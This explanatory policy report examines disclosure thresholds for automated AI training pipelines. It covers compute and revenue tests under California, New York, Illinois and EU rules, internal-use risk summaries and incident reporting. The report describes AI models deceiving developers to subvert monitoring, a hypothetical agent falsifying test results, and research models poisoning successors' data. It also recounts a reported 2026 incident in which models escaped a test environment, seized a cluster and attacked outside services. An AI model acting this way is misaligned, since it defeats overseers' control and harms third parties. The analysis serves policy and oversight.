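# Mandatory Disclosure Thresholds for Automated AI Training Pipelines

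## What an automated training pipeline is, and what a disclosure threshold does

An automated training pipeline is a series of steps in which AI systems do much of the work of building or improving an AI model, including designing experiments, writing code, generating data, launching training runs and judging the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build some of the most capable ("frontier") models, already use their own models for parts of this work. A disclosure threshold is the point past which a company must report something to a government or the public. California and the European Union have reporting rules for frontier AI in general. Legislators, companies and researchers disagree about whether the automation of AI research needs its own threshold and where it could be set.

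### One turn of the loop

There is no agreed way to divide AI research into parts. This section uses a rough division from *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Each research cycle needs both research scientists, who decide what to try and interpret the results, and research engineers, who write the code and keep it running.

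A training pipeline starts with an idea, for example that a model would get better at mathematics if it trained on fewer, harder problems. Until recently, scientists came up with these ideas, weighed them against each other and decided how much computing power each deserved. AI systems now propose some of them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a project in which agents, AI systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer by themselves, worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. The score was the share they recovered of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000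 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents were doing much less than setting a research agenda. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

The next step is writing the code, which engineers used to do by hand. Early chatbots gave them snippets to copy, and current agents write whole files, run them and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic attributes more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026 to its own model, Claude. An automated reviewer at Anthropic also checks each proposed change for bugs before it is merged.

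The mathematics idea also needs data, namely hard problems and a way to check the answers. Engineers used to collect these problems and build practice environments by hand. One company employee at the workshop told Toner and colleagues that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. Models also filter training data and grade solutions, work that previously required human judgement.

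A full-size run is expensive, so the team tries the idea on a small model first. An engineer would set up the experiment, watch for crashes and compare the results. Anthropic tests each new model on a small version of this job, asking it to make code that trains a small model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. However, the goal and scoring are fixed in advance, and current systems do best under those conditions. Whoever runs them, small experiments may also reveal little about what works at the largest scale, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

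If the idea survives, the company commits to a proper training run, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit the data. The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 such steps a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 in a hundred days. A regulator can learn from the total how much arithmetic went into a model, but not whether a person or a program started the run. Engineers used to watch over these runs and fix problems themselves. In one case at Anthropic, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the machines. Claude isolated an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. The company would have expected the work to take two to three days.

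The last step is evaluation. People used to write the tests and read the outputs, but models now do much of the grading. If the new model is better, the company's researchers start using it, often before the public can. The ideas and code for the next model then come partly from this one.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Many writers define the term more strictly. Anthropic uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says it has not reached that point. Legislators have to choose between the two definitions. A disclosure rule that used the strict one would not have required a report from Anthropic so far, while the looser one arguably fits what the company already describes. Even that fit is uncertain, because IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank)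 noted in August 2026 that independent benchmarking by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in the growth of capabilities.

The deeper disagreement is about how fast the loop could run. On one view, the tasks that AI cannot do limit the overall speed. If AI made four-fifths of the work instantaneous and the remaining fifth stayed at human speed, the whole would go only five times faster. On the other view, the remaining fifth soon shrinks too. Chan and colleagues address part of this question with a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort after full automation. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the growing AI workforce outruns diminishing returns, and fades if *r* is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields, with substantial uncertainty and on the assumption that no other bottleneck appears. Better data from inside companies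 would help but might not end the argument, because Toner and colleagues found that each side can explain away contrary evidence.

### How much a person still does

Saying that an AI did a piece of work can describe very different arrangements. A filter that removes duplicate problems from the training data, for example, could be built in three ways. With assistance, an engineer writes the filter and accepts or rejects lines that a model suggests. With delegation under review, an agent writes and tests the filter at her request, and she reads the result before anyone uses it. With no human review, an agent finds the duplicates and writes a filter, a second model approves it, and the filter goes into the next training run.

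Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes a finer scale from Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, where an AI system finds the problem, develops and tests a solution, and deploys it with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic placed 26% of its AI research work at AL4 in August 2026 and none at AL5.

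A task can count as "supervised" on that scale even if no person has looked at most of its steps. Anthropic says that an automated monitor checks every action its agents take on its most-used internal platform, and that a separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. There is also pressure to rely less on human review, since Anthropic expects it to become the bottleneck if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it.

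### Why outsiders see so little

Nearly all of this happens under internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work, whether or not it releases the model. A customer or regulator can test a released model to find out what it does, but not whether people or agents ran the experiments behind it. By the time they test it, the company may already be using a better model internally. Chan and colleagues warn that substantial automation could happen without being visible to anyone outside the company.

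Most disclosure is voluntary, and Toner and colleagues call it patchy. Collecting the figures takes effort, the details of a workflow may be worth money to a rival, and a company looking for investors has reason to pick flattering numbers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) concedes that outsiders cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories, and offers some figures of its own.

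Access alone does not solve this problem. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusually good access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways anyway.

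### The five parts of a disclosure rule

A rule that forces some of this into the open has to settle who is covered, what triggers a report, what the report contains, how soon it is due and who receives it. Here is an invented one:

> A company that spends more than $2 billion a year on AI research must notify the national AI office within 30 days of the end of any month in which AI systems launched more than half of its training experiments without a person's approval. The notice must state the share, name the models that launched the experiments and describe how staff oversee them.

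The spending threshold determines which laboratories are covered, and it applies before automation is considered. A ten-person laboratory that spent less than the threshold would not have to disclose anything, even if its pipeline ran with no human involvement.

The trigger is the month in which unapproved launches exceed half of all launches. A covered company might go for years without reaching it. The coverage test and the trigger together make up the disclosure threshold. A weakness of this threshold is that a manager can lower the unapproved share by approving 500 experiments with a single click, without changing anything about the work. A trigger can also be an event, such as a model escaping its test environment, or a date, such as a yearly filing deadline. Neither requires counting launches, but an event may come too late to serve as a warning, and a yearly filing can be months out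 of date.

The disclosed share alone would let the office plot a trend, and the description of oversight would help it decide whether to worry. The office would learn little about *r* from either. To learn more about *r*, Chan and colleagues want to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing for experiments and computing for the AI systems that do research labour.

A 30-day deadline seems short compared with a training run, which can take three months or more. But a company could instead keep improving the same model after its main training, which Chan and colleagues consider as one way to avoid long runs, and 30 days would then seem slow. Some drafts set shorter deadlines. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a private draft that would give outside evaluators 72 hours to tell the US Department of Commerce about any imminent risk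 of a type the draft lists.

The invented notice goes to a government office and is not published, so it can include more detail than would be safe in a public filing. Toner and colleagues suggest giving the sensitive material to government and publishing a more general report. They also note a possible drawback of mandatory reporting. Some participants with government experience found companies quite willing to share information informally, and a strict legal duty could lead companies to leave those conversations to their lawyers.

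### What the law reaches in December 2026

No law in force at the start of December 2026 appears to be triggered by the degree of automation itself. This is hard to prove, but the evidence is consistent. In January, Toner and colleagues found that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's Code of Practice did little to expose indicators of automation. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that mandatory frameworks either failed to cover internal research use adequately or did not specify which indicators to report. Also in September, Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers and no broad US duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour.

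The position seems not to have changed since then. Tam's *United States*, a survey from late November 2026, reports that the federal proposals have not become law. California's act, in force since January, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, Illinois will require annual external audits from 2028, and Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. Rules like California's cover automated pipelines only indirectly. A pipeline may appear in a safety framework, or in an incident report if something goes wrong in it, but a company that went from 10% to 90% automation without an incident would not have to file a report because of that increase alone. The EU's rules have a further gap, since the AI Act may not cover internal deployment outside the EU.

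The measures that come closer have only been proposed. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make firms disclose AI's role in developing new models. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November, including wider incident reporting and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Federal legislation has largely stalled, though Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks that could change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

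Several rival proposals would fill the gap. Some, such as Anthropic's draft bill, put duties on the companies with the biggest training runs and budgets, since an office can count those things. Others would impose duties once a model can do a certain level of research work. Chan and colleagues see a case for that, and also ask governments to consider standardized reports of measured automation. IFP would have companies publish their automation data voluntarily and keep legal duties for matters such as risk management and incidents. Others want limits in place of reports, or in addition to them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His outline includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic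 CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders think that is too weak, and have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently.

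## Thresholds based on computing power, spending and revenue

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all use the amount of computation that went into a model to decide which developers their frontier AI rules cover. The three states add a revenue test for their heavier duties. Neither computation nor revenue measures how much of the development work AI did, so these tests can at best identify the companies whose automation is worth asking about. There are still good reasons to start with them.

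### The case for size

A company knows roughly how big a training run will be before it begins. It has to choose the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), gather the data and reserve the chips, and these choices determine the total computation fairly closely. The finished model's abilities are much harder to predict. The company discovers them through testing, and by then its own researchers may already be using the model. An office that wants notice before training starts therefore has little besides the planned amount of computation on which to base a threshold.

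Auditors can also check a developer's computing figure against the records that chip makers, power companies and cloud providers keep of what they sold. No such records exist outside the company for the share of research done by AI. California's legislators seem to have valued outside verification. Their Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, requires a yearly review of its definitions. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, the reviewers must aim for definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply early, and that outsiders can verify.

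A threshold of 10^26 FLOP keeps small firms out without requiring them to apply for an exemption. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, both illustrative figures, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $139 million. At that cost, a university department or a ten-person start-up can usually be sure that the rules do not apply to it.

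Automated pipelines add another argument for thresholds based on computing power, because agents need chips to run the experiments they propose. In a laboratory with thousands of agents and few chips, most experiments would have to wait. If so, automation could change the pace of progress most at the companies with the most computing power. This is plausible, but it depends on experiments continuing to need a lot of computing power, and one aim of the research is to reduce that need.

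### Where 10^26 came from

The figure in the state laws goes back to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which is no longer in force. The order told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters.

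In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to put this into practice. Companies would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter in which they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. Because planned runs counted, the government would have learned of some models before they were trained. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

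No model on the market had passed 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order, according to *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article from the Center for Data Innovation. The Center, a think tank that wants the definition changed, sees no strong technical basis for the number. That seems right, although the threshold needed little technical basis to cover the next generation of models and exempt existing ones. The bigger problem is that legislators kept copying the number after that generation had arrived.

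### The coverage tests

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Computation for one model | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in yearly revenue, for the heavier duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, some duties a year later | Over 10^26 operations | Same as California |
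| EU AI Act | In force | Over 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | None |
| US executive order of 2023 | Revoked January 2025 | Over 10^26 operations | None |
| ARI's blueprint | Advocacy proposal | At least 10^26 FLOP | At least $100 million a year on training, in addition to the computation test |

California's act defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Anyone who has trained one, or has begun training a model with the intention of using that much computation, is a "frontier developer" and has some basic duties. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. These include providing summaries of risk from internal use, the duty most relevant to automated pipelines.

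The revenue does not have to come from AI. A small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would have to include the chain's grocery sales. An investor that does not control the laboratory is not an affiliate, however much it has invested, so its revenue is not counted. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the bill's supporters made several concessions to opponents, including raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition by regulation.

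New York's original law based its thresholds on spending. It covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law did not use revenue because most AI developers did not yet have much of it, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). It also covered models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, if the computing for that step cost more than $5 million.

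*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement on 27 March 2026. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, drops the spending tests and the distillation clause and adopts California's definitions. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research by the state's accredited universities.

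New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test imposes the fewest duties on the sort of company whose automated pipeline is hardest to see from outside. A laboratory might raise several billion dollars, sell nothing, and use its best model only to build the next one. It would probably have been a large developer under the original spending test, but it is only a frontier developer under the revenue test that New York now shares with California. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but it would never have to publish the basic report on a model, because that report is due when the developer makes the model available to a third party.

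Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws substantially harmonized and thinks they amount to a national standard in practice, since developers are unlikely to avoid all three states. A bipartisan discussion draft in the House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act, uses the same definition of a frontier model.

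California and New York expressly include a developer that "intends to use" enough computation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits those words and covers a person who trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model. Since a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, a developer halfway through its first such run could argue that it does not have a frontier model yet. The word "initiates" weighs against that argument, and a court would probably give it some effect. Still, the Illinois wording makes early notice, one of the main advantages of a computation test, a little less certain.

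The EU's threshold is ten times lower. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the test, or of learning that it will. Crossing the threshold therefore triggers a report, as it would have under the quarterly rule proposed in Washington. In California, the threshold only determines which developers must report when some other event occurs.

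In July 2025 the Commission published non-binding guidelines on these provisions. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act. The guidelines treat 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model may be general-purpose. This lower threshold covers many more models but carries lighter duties. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties for the modified version if the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original.

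The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would bring back the spending test at the federal level. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes to cover any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and has spent at least $100 million in the past year on training AI models of all kinds. The billion-dollar laboratory without customers would be covered, and would have to make the quarterly filings on automated research that ARI wants. A company would no longer be covered if its last big training run was more than a year ago and it had spent little on training since. ARI says it is aiming at a handful of well-resourced developers.

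Because a company must meet both of ARI's conditions, the spending test can only exclude companies. The revenue test in the state laws has the same limitation. A company with $10 billion in revenue and a thousand models, none above 10^26, is not a frontier developer in any of the three states.

### What goes into the total

How close a company is to the line depends on which arithmetic it has to add up. For the main training run, engineers use a simple estimate:

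> training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. To make its prediction for each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about four more. The estimate leaves out some smaller computations. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, it should count only the parameters in use.

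Take an invented company that trains a model of 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

> 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

The training run used 4% less computing power than the threshold of 10^26 operations, and training on another 1.7 trillion tokens would take the model over it. As it stands, the run alone does not make the company a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, and ARI's proposal would not cover it either. The run used more than nine times the EU threshold.

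After the main run, most companies go on to fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. All three state acts require the developer to add the computing power used for these stages, and for any other material modification, to that of the original run. If our company uses another tenth as much computing power on reinforcement learning, the total comes to about 1.06 × 10^26 operations, which makes the model a frontier model. A pipeline that kept improving one model in small steps would also eventually cross the threshold, because each step would count toward the total.

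The computation used in reinforcement learning is harder to count, however. The model may generate dozens of attempts at each problem, most of which the developer discards. The computation used for discarded attempts probably counts toward the total as part of the reinforcement learning, but the acts do not state this explicitly. The estimate of six operations per parameter per token is also too high for generating text, which takes about two.

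The texts differ more clearly on synthetic data, meaning training material written by a model. The state acts do not mention it. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act (recitals guide the interpretation of the articles) names it, along with pre-training and fine-tuning, among the activities meant to improve a model before deployment. If a pipeline used a large model to write and check trillions of tokens of mathematics, that computation would count under the EU act but perhaps not under California's.

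Now suppose that, before the main run, the company's agents carried out 5,000 experiments to find the best training recipe. Each trained a small model from scratch with 10^22 FLOP, enough for about 5 billion parameters and 330 billion tokens. The company then deleted these models but kept what it had learned from them.

> 5,000 × 10^22 = 5 × 10^25 FLOP
>
> 9.6 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.46 × 10^26 FLOP

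This total probably does not count in California, New York and Illinois, where the thresholds apply to the computation used to train a particular model. The 5,000 small runs trained other models and came before the original run, whereas the additions listed in the acts come after it. A regulator could argue that the list may be incomplete because the acts say the total "shall include" the listed items, but it would still have to explain how computation used on other models had trained this one. On the more natural reading, the company is not a frontier developer, even though its research programme used 46% more computation than the threshold.

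ARI's proposal leads to the same result in a different way. Its $100 million threshold covers all the company's training, so spending on the experiments would presumably count, but its 10^26 FLOP threshold applies to a single model. Even if the company had spent a billion dollars, it would not meet the computing threshold. The 2023 order also set its threshold for a single model.

The issue would arise in the EU if every figure were ten times smaller, so that the main run used 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and the experiments used 5 × 10^24. The main run alone would then be just under the EU's threshold, but the total of 1.46 × 10^25 would be over it. The recital's wording is looser than that of the state acts. One could argue that the experiments count because the company ran them to improve the final model. The company would answer that a deleted model does not improve anything. Either argument is plausible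 on the recital's wording alone.

The same amount of computing can also put a company above or below a threshold depending on what the experiments were for. If the small models had written training data for the big one, the EU's rule on synthetic data would apply. If the agents had fine-tuned the big model 5,000 times, each time starting from the last result, every step would count in the three states. If they had tried 5,000 separate versions and kept the best, only the computation used to produce that version would clearly count.

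A separate question is whose computation counts. A start-up might download a model that someone else trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tune it for a few thousand dollars. The original run counts toward the model's total, so the start-up now has a model above the threshold. In California and New York, the definition of a frontier developer refers to computation that "the person" used or intends to use, which seems to exclude the start-up. The Illinois definition lacks that phrase and is less clear. The Commission's one-third guideline addresses the problem more directly.

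### Ways past the line

The most common criticism of computation as a proxy is that developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less of it. If the computation needed for a given level fell threefold each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, and its developer could train it without coming near the American threshold. ARI calls computation an imperfect proxy for this reason. California's legislators also anticipated the problem, writing in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further laws.

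Automation strengthens this objection. Companies are using AI agents to find more efficient ways to train models, among other tasks. If the agents do this well, the next model needs less computation, so a FLOP threshold becomes less likely to cover it even as the pipeline becomes more important to monitor.

Some of the gains reduce spending more than computation. In Anthropic's test, Claude rewrites training code to run faster, mainly by doing the same arithmetic in less time. This kind of speedup lowers spending but leaves total FLOP about the same. A better training method can reduce both. Either kind of progress can take a company out of the scope of a rule like ARI's, which uses both measures and exempts companies that fall below either threshold.

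Distillation is a quicker way to the same result. The Center for Data Innovation lists it among several techniques for making a small model that keeps much of a large one's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. New York had a clause covering distillation but dropped it. A company that distils its own frontier model is still a frontier developer because of the original model, so the clause's removal matters mainly when one company distils another company's model.

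The 5,000 experiments escape the threshold in a different way, and the company need not be trying to evade the law. Trying ideas at small scale is ordinary good practice, and agents make it possible to try thousands with little staff time. As more of a company's computation moves from the final run into experiments, a threshold based only on the final run covers less of what the company does.

Computation used after training is even harder to include. The Center observes that newer reasoning models do much of their computing when they answer a query, and training totals leave that out. They also leave out the computing done by agents working in a research pipeline. At an estimated two operations per parameter for each token generated, the 400-billion-parameter model could produce 125 trillion tokens of code, plans and analysis with 10^26 FLOP, about three times as much text as it was trained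 on. None of this computation counts under any of these texts unless some of the output becomes training data, even though it is the most direct measure of AI research labour that a chip could supply.

Over time, the threshold also has the opposite problem of covering too many models. The Center, citing Epoch AI, notes that Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26 in February 2025. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed that figure by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Legislators who want the rules to apply only to a handful of developers would raise the threshold, while those who worry about small, efficient models would lower it. No revision can satisfy both groups, because they disagree about the threshold's purpose.

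### How far the replies go

Defenders of size tests usually expect to revise the 10^26 figure within ten years, and the texts provide for this to very different degrees. California's Department of Technology must make recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but the Legislature has to pass a new law to change the number. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) therefore overstates the process when it describes the definitions as due for annual updating. The agencies in New York and Illinois must include any recommended changes in yearly reports that start in 2028 and 2029. The European Commission can amend its thresholds itself, through a delegated act, and ARI would likewise require the regulator to review the computation figure on a fixed cycle and adjust it.

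The Commission's power looks better suited to a measure that goes out of date this quickly, but frequent changes make it harder for developers to plan. A developer planning a run a year ahead needs to know what the threshold will be when the run ends, and early certainty was one of the reasons for counting FLOP. Changing the figure also would not fix how the total is defined. Lowering it to 5 × 10^25 would cover the company with the 5,000 experiments, but only because its main run would then exceed the threshold. Another company could use twice as much compute on experiments, keep its final run just under the new figure and not be covered.

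Company-level tests work better when training is split across many runs. If a law counted all the computation a company used for training in a year, the full 1.46 × 10^26 FLOP would count, whether agents used one run or 5,001. A spending test without an accompanying computation test would have a similar effect. Both would also cover companies the law was not meant for, such as an online retailer that trains thousands of harmless recommendation models. Spending also depends on accounting. A company that rents chips has an invoice for each run, while one that owns them has to decide how much of their purchase price, electricity and upkeep to count as training.

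Revenue is the easiest of these figures to audit, and it is a fairly good measure of who can afford to comply. It is a weak indicator of the scale of research, since a company can have large sales and a small laboratory, or the reverse. A revenue threshold also takes effect late. A developer whose revenue jumps from $100 million to $5 billion in one year does not become a large frontier developer until the next.

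The most persuasive defence of size thresholds is that computation or spending should only be used to select which companies an office looks at, with other criteria determining what they have to report and when. The EU already does part of this, since its 10^25 threshold creates a presumption and the argument then moves to what the model can do. ARI wants the regulator to eventually adopt a workable definition based on capabilities, with technical help from CAISI, the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. The Center wants Congress to tell CAISI to develop one now.

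A first filter of this kind can be too wide if the next question is easy to answer. A company that crosses the threshold without automating much could say so on a single page. If the filter is too narrow, an office would ask nothing of the companies below it and would learn about a small laboratory with a highly automated pipeline only by luck. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations therefore seems a better place to start than the 10^26 of the American states, and a yearly total for the whole company would be better than a total for one model.

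## Duties to report on internal use and safety incidents

Companies that meet the size tests must send regular summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use and notify the authorities after a serious incident. Both duties can apply to a company's own use of a model. California already requires both, New York will from January, and a federal bill would extend the same pattern nationwide.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

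Under California's SB 53, a large frontier developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its frontier models. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it specifies in writing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same duty, but the summaries will go to an office within the Department of Financial Services, and that office must agree to any other schedule.

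Both laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

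An automated pipeline could pose a risk like this. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) warns that a research model with the wrong goals, or one compromised by an attacker, could put exploitable flaws into code or poison its successors' training data. A company that took this risk seriously would assess it, and its summary would then have to explain something about how its agents work. Another company with an identical pipeline might see the agents as a way to save engineers' time and leave them out of its assessment. Neither state asks companies what share of experiments agents launch or how many changes people review.

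The phrase "any assessment" causes another problem, since a developer that has assessed nothing arguably has nothing to summarise. A developer could not avoid assessments for long, because the law requires it to follow its published safety framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the developer writes the framework itself, so a cautious one might promise a new assessment after every major internal update, and a less cautious one might promise one a year.

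The framework must also explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally". New York's act does not define "extensively". Use by fifty researchers all day probably qualifies. Use by three researchers whose agents run ten thousand experiments with the model should too, but a company could argue that use by three people is not extensive.

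The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to covering automation. Charnock and colleagues quote a measure that requires a model report to describe the model's past and expected uses, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating models. An honest description of a research model would have to mention the pipeline. However, the report is due only when the developer puts the model on the market. If staff have already used the model for six months by then, the EU's AI Office receives the description six months after that use began. If the company never releases the model, the office may never receive one.

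As Charnock and colleagues also observe, neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts a company should give, so two developers could submit summaries that comply with the law but can't be compared.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way. It can be any of four events:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
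- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Of the four kinds of incident, only deception can require a report before anyone has suffered harm. That makes it the most important kind for automated pipelines, where a model might hide a flaw in its own experiment from the people checking it. Suppose an agent falsifies test results so that its preferred training method goes into the next model. The developer would make the first decision about whether the agent meant to subvert monitoring or had just found an easy way to score well, and about whether the episode shows a greater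 risk of catastrophe. Reasonable people could disagree about both.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unlike the American definitions, this one has no minimum number of casualties. The Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into deadlines that depend on the harm, from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for damage to property, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

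| Text | Status in December 2026 | Must a developer report a loss of control that hurts nobody? | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | No, unless it falls under another part of the definition | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Same as California | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Act in force; the Code is voluntary | Only if it causes a listed harm or, under the Code, a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
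| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill, in committee | Yes | 72 hours after reasonable belief |

All of these deadlines depend on when the developer learns of an incident, and how the law defines that moment can matter more than the number of days allowed. In New York, the 72 hours can start as soon as a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait to finish a long internal investigation. California's deadline runs from "discovery", which leaves a developer more room to argue that it was still establishing whether an incident had occurred. Under either test, a developer that monitors its agents poorly learns of an incident later, so its reporting deadline also comes later.

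If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours. The developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The report is short. New York's office will ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of a model. A company could answer the last question with a simple yes. The office would then know that the event happened inside the company's own work, but not whether a person or an agent had started the training run in which it happened.

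New York's civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. A laboratory with many chips but little revenue must therefore report to the state, but faces none of these penalties if it doesn't.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows why these definitions matter. According to IFP, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an internal test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

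Only California's act could have required a report, because New York's was not yet in effect. IFP's account mentions no deaths or injuries, which rules out the two parts of the definition that depend on them. Loss of control is one of those two, which seems odd, since a company whose agents take over its computers has lost control of them in any ordinary sense. The account also doesn't describe damage close to $1 billion, so it would be hard to argue that a catastrophic risk had materialized.

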